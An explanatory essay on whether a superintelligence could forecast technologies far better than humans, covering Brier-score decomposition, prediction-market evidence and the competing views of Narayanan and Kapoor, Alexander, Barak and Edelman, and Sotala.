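# Whether a superintelligence could foresee future technologies much better than humans

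## What it means to foresee a technology, and how foresight is measured

Technological foresight means holding correct, well-calibrated beliefs about technologies before they exist or spread: which ones are possible, when they will arrive, what they will cost, who will adopt them and what they will do. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. People have this ability to some degree. Some writers expect a superintelligence to foresee inventions much better than anyone does now. Others think the future is too complex, or depends too much on experiments nobody has run, for extra intelligence to help much.

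A superintelligence, in this debate, is a system whose cognitive ability greatly exceeds that of humans in almost every domain, though it still has to obey physical law. The mathematician I. J. Good called such a system an "ultraintelligent machine". Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, adds that at any given task it is either far better than every human or, where nobody could be far better, at least optimal. At tic-tac-toe, for example, it can only draw against a competent player. It also does not know everything. It could not give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human could find and correct a predictable error in its estimate, because the system would have found the error too.

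By this definition, a superintelligence forecasts at least as well as any person or group of people, but the definition leaves open how much better it is, if at all. Forecasting might be like chess, where machines now play far above the best humans, or like tic-tac-toe, where people can already play perfectly.

### Five things a forecast can be about

The National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), defined technology forecasting broadly enough to include the invention of a machine or process, its timing, its performance and how fast it spreads. A person can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, as forecasts about software that reads medical scans show.

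Foreseeing a technology can mean predicting whether it is possible, when it will arrive or what it will cost. Whether a program can find a tumour in an image as reliably as a trained radiologist depends on how much the image reveals and whether any program could extract that information. Knowing that such a program is possible isn't enough to predict when it will arrive, because it still needs researchers, labelled scans and computing power before it works anywhere. To predict its cost, a forecaster must also consider what a hospital would pay to install and run the software, check its output and deal with its mistakes.

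Who adopts a medical technology depends on doctors, managers, insurers and regulators. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to use a product, and the wider spread of that use. They argue that safety concerns slow the later steps. One of their examples is a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. Epic had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a program meant to warn doctors before they recognize the condition.

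The last thing to foresee is a technology's consequences. About a decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because software would obviously outdo them. Prospect magazine reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. This is only one hospital, but it shows that someone could have correctly predicted what the software would do, and that a large hospital would buy it, and still have been wrong about whether the number of jobs there would rise or fall.

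Errors also accumulate along the chain. If a forecaster has an 80% chance of being right about each of the five matters, given that she was right about the ones before, her chance of being right about all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

To check a forecast, someone has to turn it into a question with a date and a clear answer, such as whether half of American hospitals will let software read chest X-rays unsupervised by 2035. This works fairly well for arrival, cost and adoption, but less well for possibility, because a device that nobody has built by 2035 may still be possible. Making a question precise can also make it a worse measure of what people want to know. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The question is decided by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there gave parity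 a 95% chance by 2040, but exam results are a poor guide to whether AI can replace a professional at work.

The National Research Council held that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it, and that accuracy is not the best test. That is sensible advice for a planning office, but the dispute about superintelligence is mainly about accuracy, which has to be scored.

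### The Brier score and its two parts

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so someone who knows nothing about the questions can get 0.25 by always answering 0.5. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) used this score to compare language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts on questions about world events.

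Some of a forecaster's score is her own fault and some of it is not. Let p be the best probability that anyone could obtain from the available information, and let q be the probability that the forecaster states. With probability p the event happens and she scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and she scores q². Her expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

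The equality can be checked by multiplying out both sides. The first term on the right, p(1 − p), does not depend on q. It is the irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor with that information. The second term, (q − p)², is the reducible error. It shrinks as the forecaster's probability, q, gets closer to the best one, p, and is zero when the two are equal. This score therefore gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because no other probability does better on average than the one the evidence supports.

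A forecaster who answers 0.5 to two questions can expect to score 0.25 on each. If p is 0.6 for the first question, the ideal forecaster can expect 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so even a superintelligence could improve on her score by only 0.01. If p is 0.99 for the second, the ideal forecaster can expect 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which leaves room for an improvement of 0.24. That gap is 24 times as large as the first, although she is equally ignorant in both cases.

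Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that it can be small for two opposite reasons. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even the best possible performance is poor. In the formula, if p is 0.99 and the best human says 0.95, the headroom is only 0.0016, because the human is already close to p. If p is 0.6, the headroom can hardly be large for any sensible forecaster, because there is so little to know. Headroom is large only when the answer can be found in the evidence and people still get it wrong.

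One can infer little about a forecaster's skill from a raw Brier score without knowing which questions produced it. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) calculates that misjudging a probability by 0.1 worsens the score by 0.01 on average, while moving from events with a true chance of 0.1 to events with a true chance of 0.2 worsens even a perfect forecaster's score by 0.07. The choice of questions also matters in practice. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares the best human forecasts with a flat guess of 50%. Prediction markets improve on that guess by 0.04 Brier points on sports, while professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13 on Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical. These figures show that a limit found in one field can't be assumed to hold in another, though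 they don't measure how much further forecasts could improve.

Luck also affects forecasting scores. Hoessly simulated a perfect forecaster on 300 questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The typical score was 0.167, and 95% of runs fell between 0.144 and 0.190. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by random amounts of up to 0.2 typically scored 0.179, with a range from 0.156 to 0.203. The two ranges mostly overlap. Major new technologies don't provide 300 questions with quick answers, so there will usually be too little data to measure foresight about them directly.

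The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very low probabilities, which matters for technology because the inventions people most want to foresee often look unlikely beforehand. Suppose two forecasters give an invention chances of 1% and 0.01%, and it then appears. Their Brier scores on that question are 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same, although one forecaster thought the invention a hundred times more likely. A score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome separates them clearly, with penalties of about 4.6 and 9.2. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason to prefer the logarithmic score, which is that the total is the same whether one treats several predictions as one big question or as separate small ones. Error can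 still be divided into reducible and irreducible parts under the logarithmic score, but the size of the headroom changes.

### Why "irreducible" depends on what one knows

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts the return of a comet, where better data and models keep improving the forecast, with the roll of a die, where even a perfect forecaster can only state the odds. A question can move between these categories as the available information changes, because p was defined as the best probability obtainable from that information.

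*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) works through a small example that fits the scan-reading software well. Suppose the question is whether regulators will approve a certain program next year. The chance of approval is 0.9 if a clinical trial now under way goes well and 0.1 if it goes badly, and the two results are equally likely. Before the trial reports, the best available probability is 0.5 and the irreducible error is 0.25. Afterward, the best probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the irreducible error is 0.09 in both cases. No forecaster could have avoided the extra 0.16 before the trial reported, but anyone who reads the results can. The example also shows why calibration alone is not foresight. A forecaster who ignores the trial results and always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated over many such cases, but her expected error is 0.16 higher than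 it needs to be each time.

A forecaster can improve by reasoning, which moves q towards p, or by observing, which moves p itself, towards 0 or 1 if the observation is informative. Drawing a conclusion from facts already on record counts as reasoning, however hard it is. If known physics settles whether a device can work, then p is already 0 or 1, and any doubt engineers still have is reducible error. No such derivation was available for the scan reader, because nobody could deduce from physics how visible an early tumour is on an X-ray; someone had to look at many patients. And whether hospital managers will buy the program may depend on decisions they have not yet made.

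Someone who knew everything there is to know at present might still make large errors in prediction, since some systems magnify tiny unknown differences until they decide the outcome. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that the minimum possible error cannot be measured, because nobody can say what data people will collect or how good their models will become. Claims that something is unpredictable are, in their words, "entirely conditional on information sets". They add that the minimum depends on how the question is worded and how far ahead the prediction is. It is easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when, and easier to predict a vote at the next election than at the third election from now.

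A long run of human failure does not prove that a question is unanswerable or that a better mind would have succeeded. But if a forecaster beats the old record using the same information, that shows some of the old error was reducible.

### The question and four answers to it

The dispute is over how much lower a superintelligence's expected error would be than that of the best human forecasters, for each of the five kinds of forecast and at a given distance ahead. If both have the same information, the superintelligence's advantage is at most the humans' reducible error. If it can also make its own measurements and run its own experiments, it can reduce the irreducible error too, though how far and how fast is a separate question. The comparison must also specify what help the humans have, because Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work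 with its help. The parties disagree about the comparison with people, alone or in teams, who have no superintelligence to consult.

Narayanan and Kapoor think human forecasters are already near the limit, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Alexander, by contrast, gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, grants that prediction has real limits but expects that AI could still do substantially better than people. A more radical position is that nobody can predict future knowledge even in principle, because anyone who foresaw a discovery in full detail would already have made it. Some hold that new technology depends more on experiments than on thought, so a superintelligence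 would have to wait for the results like everyone else.

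## The view that human forecasters are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections follows from a more general view of where machines can beat people. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people's main weakness is slowness. Chess rewards long, fast calculation, so programs now far outplay the best humans, and a grandmaster working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it picks. They think few real tasks are like this. When a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. In many other areas, the outcome is partly random, and trained people already do about as well as the randomness allows. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people in two such areas, forecasting geopolitical events and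 persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained human forecasters, preferably working in teams and using simple automated tools. They admit that their prediction is a little vague because they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. Poor calibration is a reducible error, so an AI that corrected only such failings would beat the humans, but nobody has set a threshold for beating them "meaningfully".

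Their view also combines two claims, that world events contain a lot of irreducible error and that human forecasts contain little error of any other kind. The first could be true without the second. Suppose the best available probability is 0.6 for each of a hundred elections. The irreducible error, measured by the Brier score, is then 0.24, which is high. But a pundit who says 0.9 every time can expect to score 0.33, so she is far from the limit even though the elections are hard to call. To defend the view, someone has to show both that the world is noisy and that the best forecasters' probabilities are close to the best possible ones. Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview, not to defend each part of it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

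### Football, baseball and films

Some of the evidence for this view comes from a study unrelated to AI. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) examined how much better prediction markets are than simpler methods. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet works as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when a team wins sells for 60 cents, the team's implied chance of winning is about 60%. The researchers, who worked at Yahoo, chose sports and films because these provide many events with quick, clear results and have large, mature markets.

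For American football they compared two betting markets with two polls and two formulas. The cruder formula gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, which is how often home teams had won over 31 years. The better one also used the teams' recent records:

chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (R₁ − R₂)/2

Here R₁ is the share of the home team's last 16 games that it won, and R₂ is the same figure for the visitors. If the home team had won 12 of 16 and the visitors 4 of 16, the formula would give 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.83. It ignores injuries, weather and nearly every other factor that fans discuss. For films, the simple model used the number of screens a film opened on and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened.

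Goel and colleagues measured error by squaring the difference between each forecast and the outcome, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For probability forecasts, this is the square root of the Brier score.

| What they predicted | Crude baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of victory in over 7,000 football games (points) | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Home win in 19,633 baseball games (probability) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
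| Opening revenue of 97 films (natural logarithm of dollars) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets beat the simple models by 3% in football, by almost nothing in baseball and by 6% on films. In football they were only 1% better than the average guess of people in an online forecasting contest. On films, the market was typically off by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the simple model and 6.7 for the baseline, which assumed that every film would earn the recent average of $8.1 million.

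These results support the near-limit view because people in a betting market can make money by finding what others have missed. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008. If so many people with money at stake can improve on a three-number formula by only 3%, perhaps there isn't much more to know before kickoff. The researchers also looked for patterns in the market's mistakes. They built a model that combined the market's forecast with which teams were playing and whether the market favored the home side, but it predicted no better than the market did. They concluded that there "may be rather severe limits to prediction".

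That "may" is needed because two methods can score almost the same either when both are near the best possible score or when both miss the same things. The bettors, contest entrants and researchers were all human and worked from much the same public information, and the search for patterns could only find mistakes related to the teams and the favorite. Goel and colleagues also cite a contrary case, in which the political scientists Erikson and Wlezien made better forecasts than the Iowa Electronic Markets, a well-known election market. A poll records opinion on the day people answer it, so a candidate who leads months before an election is less likely to win than the poll suggests, and Erikson and Wlezien corrected for this. Some of that market's error could therefore be reduced with a modest calculation from public data.

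### Are sports a fair test?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects first to the way the study reports its results. Knowing which teams are playing and how good they are cuts the football error from 14.5 points to 13.7. Going from there to the market cuts it to 13.3. The market's extra gain is small as a share of all the error, but it is half as large as the gain from knowing who is playing. (Alexander calls these percentage points, when they are points on the scoreboard, but the ratio is the same.)

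His main objection is that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. They cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, and they put equal numbers of players on a symmetrical field. Politics has no such rules. His figure of 0.04 Brier points for sports comes from the football market's error of 0.46 on home wins (0.25 − 0.46² ≈ 0.04). The professionals on Metaculus have gained 0.13, so they have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports figures suggest can be removed.

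Goel and colleagues had expected an objection like this, so they recalculated the football results for games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one, which made up 37% of the total. The crude baseline got worse, at 15.1 points, but the two markets, the contest entrants and the simple model all stayed between 13.0 and 13.5. Alexander isn't convinced, because even when the best team in a league plays the worst, the odds may be only 90 to 10, while the chance that the United States will bomb Canada next month is well under 1%. A test on uneven football games can't show how the methods compare on questions that lopsided. Alexander also had an AI system repeat the study with recent sports bets. It reported almost the same results as in 2010, even though the markets have grown enormously since then. He couldn't follow its reasoning, however, and doesn't vouch for it.

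The films are a better answer to Alexander, because nobody arranges for all films to earn the same amount, and the market's edge was still only 6%. But the "simple" film model had very informative inputs. As Alexander says, the number of screens already separates a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster, and the search figures show how many people are interested. Cinemas also choose the number of screens partly by guessing how many people will come. So the formula relied on forecasts from people in the business, and its success doesn't show that sophisticated forecasting adds little.

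Alexander's comparison shows that the small gains in football don't put a ceiling on forecasting in politics, but it doesn't show that the professionals on Metaculus are far below the ceiling there. A flat 50% is easy to beat. If 80% of the questions on a site end in "no", someone who answers 20% to every question scores 0.16, which is 0.09 better than 50%, without knowing anything about the questions. A forecaster who beats 50% by 0.13 still has a score of 0.12, and Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that nearly all of that is irreducible, while Alexander could argue that much of it is not.

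The test of this view is whether anyone can get well below 0.12 on the same questions with the same information. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case", says he has never found a decisive refutation of it, and expects a clear answer within two years. AI matching the best human forecasters won't settle the question, because both views allow for that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that this has likely happened on one benchmark. The two views differ over whether AI will then keep improving.

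### Reeves's narrower version

Daniel Reeves, who helped write the 2010 study, still thinks forecasting can't get much more accurate. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. He also gives the example of a game between two top teams, which is nearly a coin flip. Knowing who is at home helps slightly, and reading the star players' Twitter feeds helps even less. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting.

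Reeves thinks forecasting is an exception and that AI will eventually be "wildly superhuman at most things", whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people are near the ceiling at most other things too, and treat chess as the exception. No AI will ever be better than a child at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, but Reeves thinks it would be silly to infer from this that superintelligence won't matter much. He thinks a plateau in forecasting would be equally uninformative about AI's other abilities. Alexander would take it as a sign that the human level is hard to pass elsewhere too.

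Reeves writes that "not even a superintelligence" could do much better than a simple rule for picking the winner of a game. In a footnote he adds that he is talking about the next couple of years and that the claim may not hold for an actual superintelligence. That caveat is hard to reconcile with his explanation that games are chaotic, meaning that tiny unknown differences decide the result, which would mean that no mind with the same information could do much better. If a superintelligence might do much better, then some of what he attributes to chaos comes from a lack of knowledge or skill.

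The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, has a more sweeping answer. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself, and will become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what it can't do "moot". This doesn't answer their claim about irreducible error, which no amount of skill removes, though it would be a good reply to someone who thought AI could never reach a certain level of skill. An answer to their claim would have to show that the irreducible part of the error is smaller than they think.

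### Why distance in time might matter

Football results are known within days, while forecasts about technology often look decades ahead. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one looks. They were writing about whether AI could seize control from humans. They accept that AI will surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of scientific discovery, but doubt that it would have much advantage at planning over many years.

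They illustrate the argument with a sketched curve. As the horizon lengthens, events become more uncertain, and predicting them as well as possible takes more skill and data. Beyond some point, though, even the most sophisticated forecaster can do no better than a simple rule of thumb that anybody can apply, so additional skill gives no advantage.

Barak and Edelman's main example is weather. As a made-up illustration, suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. The best forecast for tomorrow gives a 90% chance of rain a quarter of the time and 10% otherwise. Its expected Brier score is 0.09, while always saying 30% scores 0.21, so skill can improve the score by up to 0.12. For a day two months away, the best forecast is also 30%, so even an expert can expect no better than 0.21. Barak and Edelman cite similar advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters.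 He tells forecasters to focus on questions of middling difficulty, where effort helps most, and not to waste time on those that a rule of thumb can answer or that nobody can.

The curve is plausible, but it doesn't show that people are already near the limit, because the point where forecasts stop being useful depends on who is making them. Barak and Edelman say that better technology has made weather forecasts much more accurate. For some kinds of event, the best human forecasts might be no better than a base rate after five years, while the best possible forecasts stay informative for fifteen. In that case, only a superintelligence could improve on the base rate for a ten-year question, and its advantage over people could be largest at that range. Barak and Edelman's curve is a drawing, not a plot of data, so it can't show how far apart those two horizons are in politics or technology.

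Their argument also applies to some kinds of technological foresight more than others. Barak and Edelman count designing a bridge as a short-term task, even if the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can check its stability before anybody builds it. By the same reasoning, whether a new kind of engine could work is a short-term question even if nobody builds one for fifty years, and they expect AI to be very good at such questions. The comparison with weather is much stronger for questions about who will buy the engine and how it will affect cities, because the answers depend on what millions of people decide over decades.

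Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic about the long run. They write that at the start of the first Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but it would have been "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". This is probably true of people at that time, but it doesn't follow that a much better mind with the same books and instruments would also have failed.

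### Chief executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman look for the same pattern in human careers. They use a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that gives the average scores of Swedish men in various jobs on the army's entrance tests of cognitive ability. Doctors averaged 7.4, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Economists averaged 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, or 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, a score that about one man in five reaches. Members of parliament averaged 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Yet the executives of large companies earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

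These averages reflect whom each profession selects, so they don't show how much better a clever executive does the job than a less clever one. Medical schools select students largely on academic results, so doctors would have high scores whether or not their daily work required such ability. Company boards choose executives for many other qualities, such as experience, energy and a talent for managing people.

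Suppose an executive's quality is the sum of sixteen equally important and unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and boards pick the best 0.1% of people with perfect judgment. Those people will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in overall quality, but only 3.4/√16 = 0.85 above it in intelligence, which is the Swedish figure. Yet the returns to intelligence never diminish in this model, because each additional point improves an executive's performance by the same amount. The Swedish data fit this model as well as they fit Barak and Edelman's. They do suggest that intelligence is one qualification among many for running a company, at least as boards see it.

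In a footnote, Barak and Edelman say it is implausible that companies would do better with cleverer executives than they now hire, because companies that pay executives so much would surely have noticed. But elsewhere in the essay they say that people disagree about how good even human chief executives are, and that success and failure can be hard to tell apart even in hindsight. A board that can't tell which of its past leaders did well would have trouble noticing that the cleverer ones did better.

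The scores also rise with company size, which doesn't fit Barak and Edelman's argument. Executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged 5.8, those with 25 to 249 averaged 6.2, and those with 250 or more averaged 6.7. For Barak and Edelman, a decision's range depends on how many people it involves as well as how much time, so leading a larger company is a longer-range job. If intelligence mattered less in such jobs, one might expect the scores to fall as companies grow. The rise isn't strong evidence for the opposite view, because large companies pay more and can choose from more candidates.

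The data cover only humans, and the average scores for the different jobs all lie within one standard deviation of each other, which is a very narrow range from which to extrapolate to a superintelligence. The data also contain no forecasts. A better test would give people with high and low scores the same questions, some about next month and some about the next ten years, and check whether the gap in accuracy is smaller for the longer-range questions.

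### A bound on intelligence itself

In a series of tweets in March 2026, François Chollet, a researcher who specializes in measuring AI's abilities, made a similar argument about intelligence in general. He describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He argues that making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher, because once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference. The economist Noah Smith, who quotes the tweets in Noahpinion, explains the bound by saying that even an infinitely advanced model can't extract more information from its data than the data contain.

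Forecasting, at least, certainly has such a bound, set by the irreducible error. The argument depends on how close people already are to it, which Chollet does not measure. He grants that clever people are "not quite" at the bound individually, and that machines will be faster and have unlimited memory. But, much like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

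Smith had raised a similar possibility a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch, perhaps because nobody could be much better at choosing lunch. But Smith listed forecasting with mathematics and coding as areas where AI had improved a great deal over the previous year. So even people who think that human intelligence is near a limit in some areas don't agree that forecasting is one of them.

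The investor Clifford Sosin goes further and thinks that superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". He invites doubters to talk for an hour to Anthropic's model Fable 5, then to their ten smartest friends, and ask themselves which is smarter. In his account, people know sparse facts about the world and use reasoning to fill in the gaps, which works very well in mathematics and programming. *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, Sébastien's summary of Sosin's essay "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That", lists biology, materials, economies and ecosystems among the areas where this works badly, because people there need new facts rather than better reasoning about the old ones.

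Being smarter than somebody's ten smartest friends is a much lower standard than the usual definition of superintelligence. It is also too early to conclude much from how little the world has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity had no visible effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Even a very valuable kind of intelligence could likewise have little visible effect in its first years.

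Smith himself doubts that people with tools can match everything a machine could do. He suggests that parts of the world may follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for any person to grasp or explain to a colleague. Human language seems to work this way. Linguists and programmers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little progress, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding the rules. People on a team have to share their ideas in words, so the whole team could miss such patterns, however good its computers. Smith wonders whether economics and politics have cloud laws too. If they do, some of what Narayanan and Kapoor consider irreducible error is a pattern that no human forecaster has been able to see.

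## The view that there is much room above human forecasters

Both sides agree that prediction has limits. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence wrote in 2016 that uncertainty builds up as one looks further ahead, until "things become too misty to compute any more" and extra computing power stops helping. He inferred that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Sotala quotes him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and accepts that the limits are real, but sees no reason to think humans are close to them.

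Sotala's main reason is that biology limits the size and speed of human brains. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain uses a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and wiring takes up a greater share of the volume in larger brains. These constraints are unrelated to how predictable wars or inventions are, so it would be a strange coincidence if human brains had stopped growing at exactly the point where more intelligence no longer improves predictions.

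Sotala's argument is a good one about a single brain working alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor mean trained teams with computers, which the birth canal doesn't limit. It also wouldn't be a coincidence for people to reach the limit at a task that is very easy or hopeless. The argument gives a reason to expect some room above human forecasters, but it can't show how much.

Some fields have also become predictable after looking hopeless. Weather forecasting, for example, was once mostly guesswork. In an early study by Tetlock, political experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein discussed the study in 2009 and concluded that the task was "simply impossible". They asked how anyone could have foreseen a twentieth century in which the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Tetlock later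 found the superforecasters, who predicted events 300 days away more accurately than his other volunteers predicted events 100 days away, so some of the other volunteers' error was avoidable. However, the questions Sotala gives as examples all have near dates, such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union in June 2012. Kahneman and Klein were writing about much longer periods, and superforecasters may be as unable as anyone else to predict that far ahead.

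Sotala expects AI to do better than superforecasters partly because it could consider more factors at once. Klein found that people imagining how a situation will unfold usually track about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He was fairly accurate, except that unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had announced. A program could track thousands of variables, and after a mistake like this, it could add the government's caution as another variable.

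Considering more factors doesn't always help, though. Sotala acknowledges that the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else, but finds this encouraging because it suggests that adding a few can make forecasts much better. It could also mean that a few factors provide most of the useful information, as they seem to in football.

The AI Futures Project answers Narayanan and Kapoor with the history of forecasting. It accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level, because that level keeps rising. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters working without special software in 2020. They now name teams with simple tools.

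A reader replied in the comments that athletes also keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller amounts, as one would expect near a limit. Broken records alone therefore don't show whether forecasters are near a limit. One would also need to know whether the improvements are shrinking, and the AI Futures Project gives no figures for that. In a footnote it concedes that the limit to forecasting could be "exactly where we are now". *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast, also accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, and adds that nobody yet knows where it is.

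### Three guesses at the ceiling

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates how much room remains above human forecasters. He uses a scale from Metaculus, which compares AI systems and people on the same questions. An old version of GPT-4 scores 0, and an average person scores about the same. Someone who always says 50% scores −20, the combined forecast of a crowd scores 25, and professional forecasters score 35. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. Perfect foresight would score about 100. Alexander makes three guesses at the highest score any AI could reach, each assuming that the best possible AI would beat the best humans by as much as some earlier improvement.

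He bases his lowest guess on the 2010 study, in which markets had 3% to 6% less error than simple formulas. He calculates that an ideal AI would score 56 if it improved on the best humans by a similar proportion. His middle guess relies on Samotsvety's lead over other professionals, which is 15 points by the team's own record. Adding 15 points to Samotsvety's 50 gives 65.

The highest guess comes from a comparison with chess. When a program first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have let humans win again. Programs can now give away 2.4 pawns and still win, and Alexander rounds this up to three because their lead may still be growing. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He treats that gap as equivalent to Samotsvety's lead over other professionals, multiplies the lead by three, and gets about 85.

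To show what these scores would mean, Alexander imagines a prediction market that stands at 50% on an event that will happen, and estimates the average probability each ideal AI would assign to the event. He doesn't give Brier scores, but they can be calculated from his percentages if the AIs are well calibrated.

| Assumed gain over the best humans | Highest possible score | Average probability given to an event that happens | Brier score (a guess of 50% scores 0.25) |
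|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' gain over simple formulas | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| As large as Samotsvety's gain over other professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| As large as chess programs' gain over grandmasters | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

An average of 54% could still be useful, because the AI could give some events much higher probabilities than others. Suppose it could sort these toss-up questions into two equal groups, one in which 64% of the events happen and one in which 36% do. Of all the events that happen, 64% would come from the likelier group, so the average probability it gave them would be 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.54. In general, the average is 0.5 + 2g, where g is the amount by which the AI's Brier score beats 0.25. An average of 62% corresponds to sorting the questions into groups with chances of about 75% and 25%. Anyone deciding whether to invest in a new technology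 would pay a lot for that. Even then, about three quarters of the error on toss-up questions would be irreducible.

Alexander adds that a better forecaster would be better at noticing which questions to ask. It might have warned of something like the coronavirus pandemic before anyone thought of opening a prediction market on it. A score on a fixed list of questions doesn't measure this ability. The ability may matter even more for technology, because nobody can write a question about an invention that nobody has imagined.

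The guesses depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The figure of 50 comes from a page that Alexander calls "something of an advertisement", and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. At 40, the team's lead would be 5 points instead of 15, and the middle guess would fall from 65 to 45. The chess guess, which adds three times the lead to Samotsvety's own score, would fall even further, from 95 to 55.

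The lowest guess has a different problem. A 6% cut in the professionals' error would lower their Brier score on Metaculus by an eighth, from about 0.12 to 0.106, but a score of 56 is a third of the way from 35 to perfect foresight. The scale isn't linear, and Alexander admits that he roughly estimated some of the scores with help from AI. The 54% is better supported, because a Brier score of 0.23 on toss-ups corresponds to a 4% cut in error, which is within the range that the 2010 study found.

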